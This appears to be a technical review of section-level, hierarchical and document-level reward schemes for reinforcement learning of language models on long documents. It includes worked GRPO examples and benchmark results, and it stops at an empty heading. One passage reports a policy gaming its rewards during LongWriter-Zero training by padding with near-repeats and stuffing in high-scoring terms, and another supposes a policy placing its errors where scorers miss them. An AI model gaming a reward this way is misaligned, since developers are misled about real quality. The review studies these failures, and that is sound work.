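# Section-level and hierarchical rewards for long documents, and rewarding consistency between sections

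## Rewards, credit and documents with sections

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes a text, a scorer grades it, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring texts more likely. AI developers took up the method in the early 2020s for chat answers of a few hundred words. They now also use it for reports, stories and other documents of several thousand words, which are usually divided into sections. A single score for the whole document gives little information about which sections raised or lowered it, so researchers have begun to score sections separately. Some have also tried to reward agreement between sections.

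In reinforcement learning, the *policy* is whatever chooses the next action, which here is the model in training. For text, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the situation is the prompt plus everything written so far (Xiao and Zhu, 2026, *Foundations of Large Language Models*). A *rollout* is one text that the policy writes during training. Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model, token by token, towards a supplied example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback tunes whole responses instead, and also shows the model which kinds of response to avoid (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

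The score, or *reward*, commonly comes from a reward model or an LLM judge. A *reward model* is a network trained to score texts. People compare pairs of texts that answer the same prompt, and the network learns to give the preferred text the higher score. The probability that people prefer text a to text b is usually modeled as the sigmoid of r(a) − r(b), where r is the score and the sigmoid is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, so the training depends only on differences between scores. An *LLM judge* is a general language model instructed to score the text. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) separates judges that apply implicit criteria from judges that use a *rubric*, an explicit, structured list of criteria.

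### From four scores to an update

In the basic method, the update for each token is the direction in which the parameters must move to make that token more likely, multiplied by a number for how good the outcome was. The derivation in Xiao and Zhu shows that this doesn't require differentiating the reward itself, so any scorer that returns a number will work.

Raw scores make a poor multiplier. If a judge gives everything between 4 and 8, every rollout gets a push upwards, the worst included. Training programs therefore subtract a baseline, and the remainder is the *advantage*: how much better the rollout did than expected. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm, trains a second network of about the policy's own size to predict the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with that network in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several rollouts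 for the same prompt and measures each against the group:

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

In an invented example, a prompt asks for a report of about 5,000 words on a clinical trial, under the headings Summary, Methods, Results, Discussion and Conclusion. The policy writes four versions, and a judge gives them 8, 7, 7 and 4 out of 10. The mean is 6.5. The differences from the mean are 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −2.5, their squares average 2.25, and the standard deviation is 1.5. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.00, +0.33, +0.33 and −1.67. Training then makes every token of the first three reports a little more likely and every token of the fourth less likely. To keep the step small, a clip limits how much the policy can gain by changing any one token's probability, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

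Dividing by the standard deviation means that scores of 7.03, 7.01, 7.01 and 6.95 would have given exactly the same advantages, although differences that small are probably noise. Four identical scores would have produced no update. Both cases matter for long texts because LLM judges that score one text at a time may give similar scores to rollouts for the same prompt, as Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tournament-GRPO*.

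### One number for 5,000 words

Suppose the judge had also scored each section, and that each document score is simply the average of its five section scores.

| Rollout | Summary | Methods | Results | Discussion | Conclusion | Document | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 8 | +1.00 |
| 2 | 9 | 8 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 7 | +0.33 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 7 | +0.33 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | −1.67 |

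GRPO makes the bad Discussion in rollout 2 more likely, because the other four sections raised the report's reward above the group's average. It also makes the Methods section in rollout 4 less likely, even though it is the best of the four rollouts' Methods sections. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which parts of a text raised or lowered the reward. Zhang (2026) surveys 69 papers on this problem in *From Reasoning to Agentic* and calls giving every token the same advantage "a crude approximation that nonetheless works for shorter trajectories".

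Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Long Horizon*, put the difficulty into algebra for long documents. If the document's reward is the sum of its sections' rewards, the multiplier on section t is

r_t + R_−t

where r_t is that section's own reward and R_−t is the sum of all the others. In rollout 4 the Methods section beats its counterpart in rollout 1 by 2 points, while the remaining four sections trail by 22. The second difference swamps the first. The noise also grows with the number of sections. When section rewards vary independently, the variance of their sum is T times that of a single section, for T sections; when they rise and fall together, it approaches T squared. For five sections that means between five and twenty-five times the variance.

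This problem is less serious than it looks. Rewards for the sections before a given token cannot depend on that token, and Xiao and Zhu show that they drop out of the expected update. Over enough rollouts, the score of a Summary that happens to be good stops affecting how the model is trained to write the Methods section after it. Rewards for later sections can depend on the token, and some of that credit is deserved, since a Methods section that defines the outcome measure clearly makes the Discussion easier to write. Xiao and Zhu add that a choice in a text can often be judged only in the context of the whole, so a single end-of-text reward, though sparse, can be informative and accurate. The main objection to one score per document is therefore the compute it requires, because averaging out the noise takes many rollouts, each thousands of words long. Xu and colleagues, however, hold that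 the coupling between sections does harm beyond the extra variance. Their section-by-section training raised the overall benchmark score of Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, from 35.85 to 38.84.

### Three ways to split a reward

The terms "fine-grained", "hierarchical" and "multi-component" rewards often mean different things in different papers. A reward can be divided by place in the document, by the quality being judged or by level, and a training scheme may use any combination of these.

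Splitting the reward by position gives each stretch of text its own score. *SD-GRPO* (2026), which deals with long texts about images, divides the rollout into S consecutive segments and replaces its single reward with S rewards, each calculated by comparing a segment with its own reference text. Each rollout of the trial report would get five rewards. Comparing only the four Discussions, which scored 8, 2, 8 and 2, gives a mean of 5, a standard deviation of 3 and advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. Training now makes rollout 2's Discussion less likely instead of more likely. By the same calculation, rollout 4's Methods section gets an advantage of +1.51 instead of −1.67.

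Splitting a reward by quality means scoring the whole text for accuracy, style, length or some other property. *ALaRM* (2024) does this and calls its rewards hierarchical, but the hierarchy is of criteria rather than sections. It starts with a holistic score and adds scores for particular aspects once the holistic score passes a threshold.

Splitting rewards by level follows the nested structure of a document, in which an outline sets out the sections and the sections make up the whole. A score for the outline can reward the policy for giving side effects their own heading before it has written any text there, and a score for the document can reward the balance between a long Results section and a short Conclusion. Neither score is the sum of the section scores. The term "hierarchical" is also misleading here, because *Towards Hierarchical Multi-Step Reward Models for Enhanced Reasoning in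 Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for a reward model that learns from both single reasoning steps and merged consecutive steps but, once trained, still scores one step at a time.

Where a reward applies and what quality it measures are easy to confuse, because some qualities have a natural place in the text and others do not. A misspelt drug name can be traced to one word, but excessive length can't be traced to any particular place. *RELATE* (2026), a system for writing advertisements, is trained by assigning credit at the level of detail natural to each reward. Where it has no reliable way to trace a reward to particular tokens, it applies that reward to the whole response. A scheme that scores five sections for three qualities each must combine fifteen scores into an update, and the weights and gates used to combine them cause their own problems.

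The simplest way to put section scores back together is to add them. Xiao and Zhu write the total for a text y, in answer to a prompt x, as

r(x, y) = r(x, y, ȳ₁) + r(x, y, ȳ₂) + … + r(x, y, ȳₙ)

where ȳ₁ to ȳₙ are the segments. Each term takes the full text y as an input as well as its own segment, so a scorer may use the surrounding sections when it grades one of them. Many scorers will not. Human preferences for single segments are also hard to collect, and Xiao and Zhu suggest a way round this: have a strong language model rate the text up to the end of segment k, rate it again without segment k, and credit the segment with the difference. Added up, those differences cancel in pairs until only the rating of the complete text remains, less a constant for the empty page. The total is then the same as under a single document score, and only its distribution over the text has changed.

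That distribution matters only if the algorithm uses it. If the program adds the segment scores and passes GRPO the sum, every token again gets the same advantage, as in the table. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant that keeps the scores separate. It rewards each reasoning step, normalises those rewards across the whole group, and sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards for its own step and all later ones. If this variant were applied to the trial report, a weak Summary would not count against the Discussion's tokens, but the Summary's tokens would still be rewarded or penalised for every later section.

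### Fine-grained feedback in 2023

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) split the reward both by place in the text and by the quality being judged in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, which later papers on segment rewards tend to start from. They used PPO to train models that are small by today's standards on two tasks.

The first task was to make GPT-2 large continue web text without toxic language, in at most 48 tokens. A public toxicity classifier supplied the reward. In one condition it scored only the finished text, and in the other it ran after every sentence and the reward was based on how much that sentence had changed the toxicity. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward apart from a constant, by the same cancellation as above, so the comparison comes close to isolating the effect of when the reward is given. Average worst-case toxicity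 was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with the sentence reward. The sentence reward also kept the text more fluent and reduced toxicity in fewer training steps, but it required more calls to the classifier.

For the second task, Wu and colleagues trained T5-large to answer questions from supplied passages. Annotators marked three types of error, and the researchers trained a reward model for each type, using units of text on which annotators could agree. The first model scored each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence, the second scored each sentence for factual errors, and the third scored the whole answer for missing information. They multiplied each reward by a weight for its error type and applied it at the last token of the text it covered. For comparison, they also trained T5-large on ordinary preferences between whole answers.

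On 200 test questions, annotators found the fine-grained model's answer more complete than the preference-trained model's in 39 cases and less complete in 19, with the rest tied. The fine-grained model also made fewer factual errors. Annotators preferred its answer overall in 61 cases and the other model's in 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Its answers contained almost as much irrelevance and repetition as those of the model trained without reinforcement learning, and the relevance and completeness rewards conflicted during training.

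A more durable argument for splitting rewards by quality is that narrow questions are easier to grade. The reward model for missing information picked the right answer of a pair 70.9% of the time, while the one for overall preference did so 57.2% of the time, not far above chance. Annotators also agreed with one another more often on specific errors than on which answer was better. But the reference answers in this task averaged about 65 words and had no sections, which left little room for inconsistency between their parts.

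### Where the sections disagree

A 5,000-word report has plenty of places where sections can contradict each other. In rollout 1, the best of the four, the Methods section gives the number of participants enrolled as 412, but the Results and Conclusion give it as 421. Each section reads well alone, and the judge's marks of 7, 9 and 8 are fair for the writing in each.

The document score gives all three sections an advantage of +1.00. Scoring the sections separately gives −0.90 for Methods, +0.94 for Results and +0.85 for the Conclusion, but these differences are unrelated to the number of participants. Results and the Conclusion, which both contain the figure 421, become more likely, while Methods becomes less likely because two other rollouts had better Methods sections.

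The report lacks *consistency*, the absence of conflict between what different sections state or imply. Consistency is narrower than *coherence*, which is how well the parts follow from one another. Rollout 1 may be perfectly coherent, since the Discussion follows from the Results and the Conclusion follows from the Discussion, but two numbers several pages apart disagree. If each scorer receives only its own section, no term in the sum depends on both numbers, and changing the weights cannot create one. A scorer that receives the whole document could in principle detect the mismatch, but it would still have to determine which section to penalize, and the text alone does not settle whether 412 or 421 is the true figure.

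## Scoring the whole document at once

A *document-level reward* is one score for the finished text. Developers usually calculate it by combining several scores that each cover the whole document, such as one for length and one for general quality. A simple formula can score length, but general quality needs a reward model or an LLM judge, which can reward only the differences that its training examples or instructions cover. If they don't cover consistency between sections, the scorer may miss that one section reports 412 participants and another reports 421.

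### LongWriter-Zero's three rewards

*LongWriter-Zero* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-32B to write long texts, using the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO with three rewards, for length, writing quality and format. The team, which is not the one behind the 2023 experiments, selected prompts that called for long answers from real chatbot conversations and let the model write up to 14,000 tokens for each.

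For the length reward, a separate language model reads the prompt and predicts a suitable range, from L_lower to L_upper words. If the prompt asks for a particular length, the range extends 10% to either side of it. The reward then depends on the number of words in the text, len:

| Length of the text | Reward |
|---|---|
| Below L_lower | len / L_lower |
| From L_lower to L_upper | 1 |
| Above L_upper | (L_max − len) / (L_max − L_upper) |

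A trial report of 5,000 words would have a range of 4,500 to 5,500. A version of 3,600 words would get 0.8. If L_max, the length at which the reward falls to zero, were 10,000 words, a version of 7,750 words would get 0.5. The formula only counts words, so 5,000 words of filler would get full marks.

The writing reward comes from a reward model that Wu and colleagues built on a larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, and trained on human preferences between pairs of texts. For a prompt x, a preferred text y_w and a rejected text y_l, training minimizes

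loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ is the sigmoid. If the two texts get the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the preferred text is 2 points ahead and rises to 2.13 when it is 2 points behind. The loss contains nothing about why people preferred one text to the other. The reward model was meant to learn fluency, coherence and helpfulness, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't cover detailed factual accuracy. It could learn to mark down contradictions only if the people who labelled the pairs spotted them often enough to affect their choices.

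The format reward checks that the output is one planning segment followed by one answer. It also penalizes repetition, because a policy can otherwise reach the target length by repeating nearly the same paragraph. The training program converts each of the three rewards into an advantage before averaging, so that no single reward dominates.

Two benchmarks measured the results. On WritingBench, a critic model scores each answer out of 10 against five criteria specific to the prompt. On Arena-Write, a judge compares each answer with those of six other models, and the wins and losses give an Elo rating, as in chess.

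| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | WritingBench | Arena-Write |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 8.08 | 964 |
| Three rewards, no planning step | 8.04 | 668 |
| Three rewards, with planning | 8.12 | 1221 |
| Three rewards, with planning and extra pretraining on books and reports | 8.69 | 1447 |

The last row is the finished LongWriter-Zero. It scored about the same as the much larger Qwen3-235B on WritingBench, where Qwen scored 8.68, and well above Qwen's 1343 on Arena-Write. These results depended on the planning step as well as the rewards. Without planning, reinforcement learning did no better than ordinary fine-tuning on WritingBench and much worse on Arena-Write. Wu and colleagues never removed one reward at a time, so the contribution of each is unknown.

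The Arena-Write judge was Qwen2.5-72B, the same model the writing reward is built on, so the two may share preferences. A separate comparison on about 200 user requests, judged by GPT-4.1, partly addresses this concern. LongWriter-Zero's win rate was above 62% against each of six other models, counting a tie as half a win. Human annotators also preferred it to DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, although they recorded more ties.

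The policy exploited gaps in the rewards during training. It sometimes reached the required length by repeating passages with small changes, which the repetition check could miss. It also relied on stock openings such as "Early morning" and inserted sophisticated terms that the writing reward scored highly. Wu and colleagues strengthened the checks, which reduced these behaviors but didn't eliminate them. They didn't measure how often the finished texts contradicted themselves.

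### A checklist for each instruction

General qualities such as fluency and coherence don't cover everything an instruction asks for. A story in the style of O. Henry needs a twist at the end, for example, but a story can be fluent and coherent without one. *ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) therefore scores each text against a checklist derived from its instruction.

A large language model first lists what the user's instruction asks for and what the user probably expects but didn't say. For a user who wanted a layout for a set of hard disks, the checklist included whether the two smallest disks served as boot devices, which the user had specified, and whether the layout allowed for future expansion, which the user had not mentioned. The 32,000 training instructions had an average of 5.48 requirements each.

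A small model, Qwen3-8B, then reads the finished text and gives each requirement a score s of 1 if the text fully meets it, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. For N requirements, the constraint reward is the average:

R_C = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

The total reward is the average of R_C and a length reward. The length reward is 1 for a text within 20% of the target length and exp(−0.5(δ − 0.2)) otherwise, where δ is the difference from the target as a fraction of the target. This is lenient, since a report of half the requested length gets 0.86, whereas LongWriter-Zero's formula would give it 0.56.

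Chen and colleagues compared the checklist with a conventional LLM judge that rated general quality. The same Qwen3-8B did the scoring in both cases. These are the WritingBench scores, converted to a 100-point scale:

| Policy | Before training | General judge | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 44.58 | 61.25 | 75.68 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 57.04 | 70.28 | 78.57 |
| Qwen3-4B, with planning | 72.43 | 79.65 | 82.56 |

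The checklist's lead over the general judge is large for the weakest policy and much smaller for the strongest. WritingBench may also favor the checklist, since both grade against criteria specific to each prompt. But the checklist also helped on Arena-Write, which has no such criteria. The 7B policy won 58.32% of its comparisons there after training with the checklist and 43.70% after training with the general judge. The general judge may have been weaker than it could have been, because Chen and colleagues adapted its instructions from a prompt for comparing two texts by removing the comparison.

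One likely reason for the difference is that the general judge gave the rollouts for a prompt very similar scores, which makes the advantages in GRPO noisy, while the checklist scores were more spread out. Narrow questions also seem to make up for a weaker scorer. The 1.5B policy reached 71.30 when Qwen3-4B checked its texts against the checklist, ten points more than with the larger Qwen3-8B as a general judge.

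WritingBench scores don't carry over well from one paper to another. Chen and colleagues report a score of 80.30 for LongWriter-Zero, compared with the equivalent of 86.9 in its own paper. In their results, it also scores below a newer version of DeepSeek-R1.

### Rewarding discourse structure

A checklist shows whether a report has the required parts, but not how well they fit together. *Align to Structure* (Kim, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2026) tested two rewards for structure by using PPO to train Qwen2-1.5B to write essays.

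For the simpler reward, a 72-billion-parameter language model rates the essay from 0 to 5 on logical flow, organization from general to specific, and balance between points. The reward is the average of these ratings. When Kim and colleagues tested the scorer on school essays that experts had graded, its scores correlated moderately with the experts' scores (0.37 to 0.47).

The other reward draws on Rhetorical Structure Theory, a linguistic theory of how the parts of a text relate to one another. A parser cuts the essay into short units, averaging 20 tokens, and joins them step by step into a tree. It labels each join with a relation such as cause, contrast or elaboration, and marks which part carries the main point and which supports it. In the trial report, "two hospitals withdrew" might join "enrollment fell short" as its cause, and the pair might then join a longer passage as an elaboration.

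A program counts the small patterns of relations that recur in these trees, some of which are more common in human writing than in machine writing. A classifier takes the text and the counts and estimates whether a person wrote the text. That estimate is the reward, so the method rewards resemblance to human writing, on the assumption that people structure their essays better than machines do. To give the policy more specific feedback, the training program also adds 1/(2n) to the reward of each token in a typically human pattern of n tokens.

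The parser can handle only 400 to 512 tokens at a time, so Kim and colleagues split longer texts into chunks, parsed each one separately and pooled the counts. A 5,000-word report would produce a dozen or more trees, and none would connect Methods to Results. The pooled counts describe the whole document but contain no information about relations between distant sections.

GPT-4o compared essays of about 700 tokens written for 1,000 prompts. It generally rated the models trained for structure above the original model and one trained with a general-purpose reward model. The tree-based reward produced larger gains than the simpler structure reward. On summaries of long government reports, the tree-based reward raised ROUGE-L, which measures how closely the wording and its order match an expert's summary, from 50.39 to 52.81. The simpler reward reached 52.30 and the general-purpose reward 50.47.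 Some of what the policy learned from the simpler reward was easy to imitate, such as using more section headings and more words like "therefore" and "moreover".

Well-organized text can still contradict itself. One of the sample essays published by Kim and colleagues responds to a prompt asking for an argument against the claim that there is no universal right or wrong. The five-paragraph essay opens by calling that claim misguided, but its conclusion concedes that "there may be no universal right or wrong perspective".

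*DOCREWARD* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses "structure" in a visual sense that includes margins, white space, section breaks and page headers, and "style" to include fonts and heading formats. Its reward model scores images of the pages. The researchers trained it on 117,000 pairs of documents with identical text and different formatting. Its choices matched human preferences 82.3% of the time, compared with 67.7% for GPT-5 when GPT-5 scored each document separately. Because both documents in a pair have the same words, the training deliberately leaves out the quality of the writing, and a contradiction in the text would appear in both.

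### How well reward models judge long texts

All of these methods depend on a model that can tell good long documents from worse ones. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability in more than 20 reward models and LLM judges on question answering, answering from retrieved documents, chat, writing and mathematical reasoning.

Huang and colleagues took prompts from existing collections and generated answers with more than 15 language models. Outside mathematics, GPT-4o wrote weighted criteria for each prompt and scored the answers against them. The researchers grouped one chosen answer with three lower-scoring ones, and kept the set only if Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed that the chosen answer was better than each of the others. A model under test succeeds only if it ranks the chosen answer above all three, which random guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. In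 mathematics, the test pairs a correct solution with an incorrect one.

The 22 models in the main results scored between 60.9% and 74.9% overall. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B, a reward model with only 3 billion parameters, came first, just ahead of GPT-4.1 at 74.6%. On the writing tasks alone, scores ranged from 56.9% to 83.1%. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer judges may well do better.

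Huang and colleagues' own table gives only weak support for their conclusion that reward models lag significantly on long texts. The same 22 models average 70.2% on long texts and 71.8% on RewardBench 2, a test with mostly shorter answers. The tasks differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that reward models become much less accurate as texts get longer.

The labels also warrant some caution because they come from language models. GPT-4o scored the answers when the benchmark was built, but it picked the labelled winner only 56.9% of the time when choosing directly among four writing samples. Judging against specific criteria apparently leads to different choices from judging overall quality. Length may also have influenced the labels, since the winning texts in the writing tasks average 2,779 tokens and the losing ones 2,090.

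LLM judges did much worse when they scored each answer separately, which is a more practical problem for reinforcement learning. GPT-4.1 fell from 74.6% to 53.1%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 73.6% to 40.8%. Judges often gave different answers the same score. These ties count as mistakes on the benchmark, and they would give GRPO no signal about which answer is better. Reward models with a numerical output rarely produce ties.

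Huang and colleagues then ran a "needle in a haystack" test to find out whether scorers detect small errors in a long text. They had Gemini 2.5 write answers of eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, and made two versions of each. In one they inserted false statements or harmful phrases, at a rate of one per 1,000 tokens. In the other they inserted similar but correct or harmless statements at the same places, so that scorers could not identify the flawed version just by noticing added text. This produced 7,200 pairs, and the scorer had to prefer the clean version in each.

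In this test, GPT-4o became less accurate as the texts grew longer, and it missed errors in the middle more often than errors near the beginning or end. Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with a numerical output, was less affected by length but detected errors more reliably towards the end of the text. Huang and colleagues suggest that this bias towards the end comes from its training pairs, which start with the same prompt and differ only later. If these patterns hold more widely, a policy could learn to make fewer mistakes in the Conclusion than in the Methods section, because mistakes in Methods would reduce its reward less.

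A contradiction is probably harder to detect than these needles. A model that knows the subject can recognize a false statement in isolation, but the figure of 412 participants is plausible until the scorer compares it with the 421 in another section.

*From Coarse to Fine* (Ren, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether scorers can tell how many of a prompt's requirements a text meets. Each prompt has five requirements on content, style, format or length. DeepSeek-R1 answered the full prompt and versions with one, two, three and four requirements removed. The more requirements the prompt kept, the better the answer should be, so the answers can be ranked without anyone grading them.

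| Scorer | Correlation with the expected ranking | All five answers in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 75.4 | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B as a judge | 85.4 | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B as a judge | 93.6 | 78.7% |
| Ren and colleagues' 7B reward model | 94.6 | 78.0% |
| Human annotators | 95.7 | 79.4% |

The correlation is the percentage of answer pairs a scorer puts in the right order minus the percentage it puts in the wrong order, so 100 would be a perfect ranking. Ren and colleagues trained their reward model on pairs they made in the same way, by removing requirements, which gives it an advantage on this test. Even so, two of the scorers came close to human performance, which is encouraging for document-level scoring.

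More accurate ranking also went with better training results, though the comparison covers only three scorers. Training Qwen2.5-7B with Ren and colleagues' reward model raised its WritingBench score from 57.0 to 64.4, compared with 62.1 using a 7B judge and 61.2 using a Skywork reward model that had ranked less accurately. The ranking test doesn't check whether sections agree with each other, so a text can meet all five requirements and still contradict itself.

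### What a whole-document score can catch

The main advantage of document-level scoring for consistency is that the scorer's input contains both sides of every conflict, whichever two of the report's five sections disagree. Section-level scoring has this advantage only if the scorer also receives the rest of the document.

A scorer that has both figures in its input may still not compare them, especially if it rates general quality. A checklist could require all sections to give the same figures. The scorer would then work more like a dedicated contradiction detector, which compares statements with one another. But ACE-RL writes its checklist from the instruction, before the report exists, so it could only state this requirement in general terms. The penalty would also be small. With five requirements on the list, failing one lowers the constraint reward by 0.2 and the total reward by 0.1.

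If the judge in the trial-report example detected the conflict between 412 and 421, it might take 2 points off rollout 1. The four scores would then be 6, 7, 7 and 4 instead of 8, 7, 7 and 4, and the advantages would be 0, +0.82, +0.82 and −1.63. Training would no longer reinforce the contradictory report, but that includes its Summary and Discussion, which played no part in the contradiction. It would also reinforce rollout 2 more strongly, including its bad Discussion.

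## Scoring each section separately

A *section-level reward* avoids such side effects because each section's score trains only the words in that section. The main test of this idea on long reports is SH-PRM, a "short-horizon process reward method" from Xu and colleagues. "Short-horizon" means that each reward comes at the end of a section instead of the end of the report.

### Eight versions of one section

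The training data contain 1,378 research reports, each with a query, an outline of three to six section titles, and the text of every section. The researchers turned them into 6,163 exercises, one per section. In each exercise, the policy receives the query, the outline, the title of the section to write, and the text of all earlier sections. It then writes eight candidates for that section.

Gemini 2.5 Flash acts as the judge and gives each candidate three scores from 0 to 5:

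- Adherence is how closely the section keeps to its title.
- Coherence is how smooth its logic is and how naturally it follows from the text before it.
- Relevance is how well it answers the query.

The reward is the average of the three. GRPO then calculates each candidate's advantage within this group of eight. All eight candidates follow the same text, so the quality of the Methods section doesn't favor any of them over the others. In the trial-report example, by contrast, each of the four Discussions followed a different Results section.

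Because the earlier text comes from finished reports, the policy writes only about 1,480 tokens per rollout, compared with about 6,400 for a whole report. However, it is never trained to continue from its own mistakes. When it later writes a full report, its Results section has to follow its own Methods section, which may be worse than the ones in the training data.

Consistency affects the reward only through the coherence score. Xu and colleagues describe coherence as covering logical flow and consistency with the earlier text, but their instructions to the judge mention only smooth logic and natural transitions. A judge following them could give a high coherence score to a Results section that reports 421 participants after a Methods section that reports 412. Even if the judge noticed the mismatch and cut the coherence score from 5 to 2, a section with 5 for both adherence and relevance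 would still average 4, the same reward as a consistent section that scored 4 on all three.

### Where the interference comes from

The mathematical argument for SH-PRM starts from the probability of a document. This is the probability of the first section, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log π(document) = log π(section 1) + log π(section 2) + … + log π(section T)

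where π is the probability that the policy assigns to each section, given the query and the text before it. Training multiplies the gradient of this sum, the direction that increases it, by the document's reward. If that reward is the sum of the section rewards, the gradient for section t is therefore multiplied by r_t + R_−t, its own reward plus all the others. Xu and colleagues call R_−t "cross-segment interference". SH-PRM removes it and multiplies the gradient by r_t alone.

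Removing the rewards of earlier sections doesn't change the expected update. The probabilities of all the sections the policy could write next add up to 1, so the gradient of log π averages to zero over those sections. The earlier rewards are already fixed when the policy writes the next section, so multiplying the gradient by them leaves the average at zero.

This reasoning doesn't apply to later sections, because their quality can depend on section t. Suppose the policy writes two openings for a three-section report and then finishes both reports:

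| | Section 1 | Section 2 | Section 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening A | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.4 |
| Opening B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

Scoring each section separately can train the policy to write worse reports. For example, opening A might be a lively summary that uses up the best material, so the later sections can only repeat it. Opening B is plainer but leaves them something to add. If GRPO compares only the first sections, A gets an advantage of +1 and B gets −1, but comparing the totals would reverse the signs.

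More training data wouldn't correct this, because every score in the table is accurate. Xu and colleagues suggest that document-level and section-level training may lead to the same best policies given unlimited data. That would be true if the choice of opening didn't affect how well the policy could write the rest, but here it does.

SH-PRM makes such cases less likely because its outline fixes each section's subject in advance, and its adherence score should penalize an opening that strays into a later section's subject. The coherence score doesn't help, since it only compares a section with the text before it. A Methods section that omits the definition of the outcome measure loses no points when the Discussion later needs that definition.

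The usual solution in reinforcement learning is to multiply the gradient by the section's own reward plus the rewards of all later sections. This takes much more generation if the candidates have to share the same earlier text, because the policy must finish the report from every candidate. For a five-section report with eight candidates per section, the policy writes 40 sections if each candidate stops at its own section, and 8 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 120 if each continues to the end. Writing eight complete reports takes only 40 sections, but then the eight Discussions would follow eight different Results sections. Xu and colleagues tested neither version, so it is unclear how much SH-PRM loses by ignoring later sections.

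### When the total misjudges a section

The other argument for SH-PRM is that noise grows with the number of sections. If each section's reward has variance σ² and the rewards of any two sections have correlation ρ, the variance of the total is

Tσ² × (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

Xu and colleagues expect some correlation in practice, because qualities such as readability tend to be similar throughout a document. They therefore warn that the variance could grow as fast as T².

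GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so a larger variance doesn't by itself make the updates larger. The important factor is how closely the document's advantage matches the advantage the section would have received on its own. *SD-GRPO*, which trains models to write long texts about images, gives the average squared difference between the two advantages as 2(1 − κ), where κ is their correlation.

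When all sections have the same variance and the same correlation with one another, κ is the square root of (1 + (T − 1)ρ) / T. For a report with five sections, this gives:

| Correlation between sections (ρ) | Variance of the total | κ | Average squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5σ² | 0.45 | 1.11 |
| 0.5 | 15σ² | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 25σ² | 1 | 0 |

If all sections of a report are equally good or bad, the total ranks reports in the same order as any one section would, so a document-level reward does no harm. The variance is also highest in this case, so the T² argument is weaker than it looks, at least for GRPO.

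Document-level rewards distort the update most when section quality varies independently, and the distortion increases with the number of sections. With no correlation between sections, the average squared difference between the two advantages is 0.85 for three sections and 1.37 for ten. Longer sections also increase the distortion, because the misdirected part of the update accumulates over more tokens. However, the formula counts every difference between the advantages as an error, including credit that a section deserves for helping later ones.

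### What SH-PRM achieved

Xu and colleagues tested three models on DeepResearch Bench, a set of 100 research queries. Each model received the same retrieved documents, and a judge graded its reports for completeness, insight, instruction following and readability. These are the overall scores out of 100:

| Model | Untrained | Best of eight | Document-level reward | One score per section | SH-PRM |
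|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 29.49 | 34.80 | 33.42 | 34.55 | 35.61 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.85 | 35.92 | 36.03 | 36.48 | 38.84 |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.09 | 26.85 | 27.60 | 29.55 | 31.16 |

"Best of eight" means that the untrained model writes eight versions and the judge picks one. For Qwen3-8B, this worked almost as well as SH-PRM, but every report takes about eight times as much computation.

SH-PRM had the highest score for all three models, but it differs from the document-level reward in two ways. It scores sections instead of documents, and it gives separate scores for adherence, coherence and relevance instead of one score based on usability, relevance and fluency. The "one score per section" column helps separate these effects. For Qwen3-32B, scoring sections instead of documents gained only 0.45 points, and using three scores added another 2.36. For the two smaller models, scoring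 by section accounts for about half of the improvement.

The researchers also tested a variant they call Vanilla PRM, which added up the three scores for each section and gave every section an advantage based on the total. On Qwen3-8B it scored 34.16, compared with 33.42 for the document-level reward and 35.61 for SH-PRM. The researchers also increased the number of rollouts per group to reduce the noise, and they conclude that noise alone can't explain SH-PRM's lead.

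That conclusion is too strong. A larger group reduces noise without eliminating it, and Vanilla PRM still included the rewards of earlier sections, which only add noise. The standard group size of eight was also already larger than the average of about four sections, so matching the group size to the number of sections may not have been a demanding test. The experiment does show that better scores are less useful when the training program adds them together.

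The document-level reward may have been a weak baseline. In one run the policy collapsed at around step 80. A penalty for drifting from the original model prevented this, but progress soon stalled, and the final gain for Qwen3-32B was only 0.18 points. Another document-level reward, the checklist in ACE-RL, raised Qwen3-4B's score by about ten points, though on a different writing benchmark. A document-level reward with more specific criteria might have come closer to SH-PRM.

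Training by section was also faster overall, although each step took longer (52.8 seconds, compared with 45.2 for the document-level reward). SH-PRM reached its target in 300 steps and 4.4 hours, while document-level training was still unstable after 450 steps and 5.6 hours.

### The judge and the human readers

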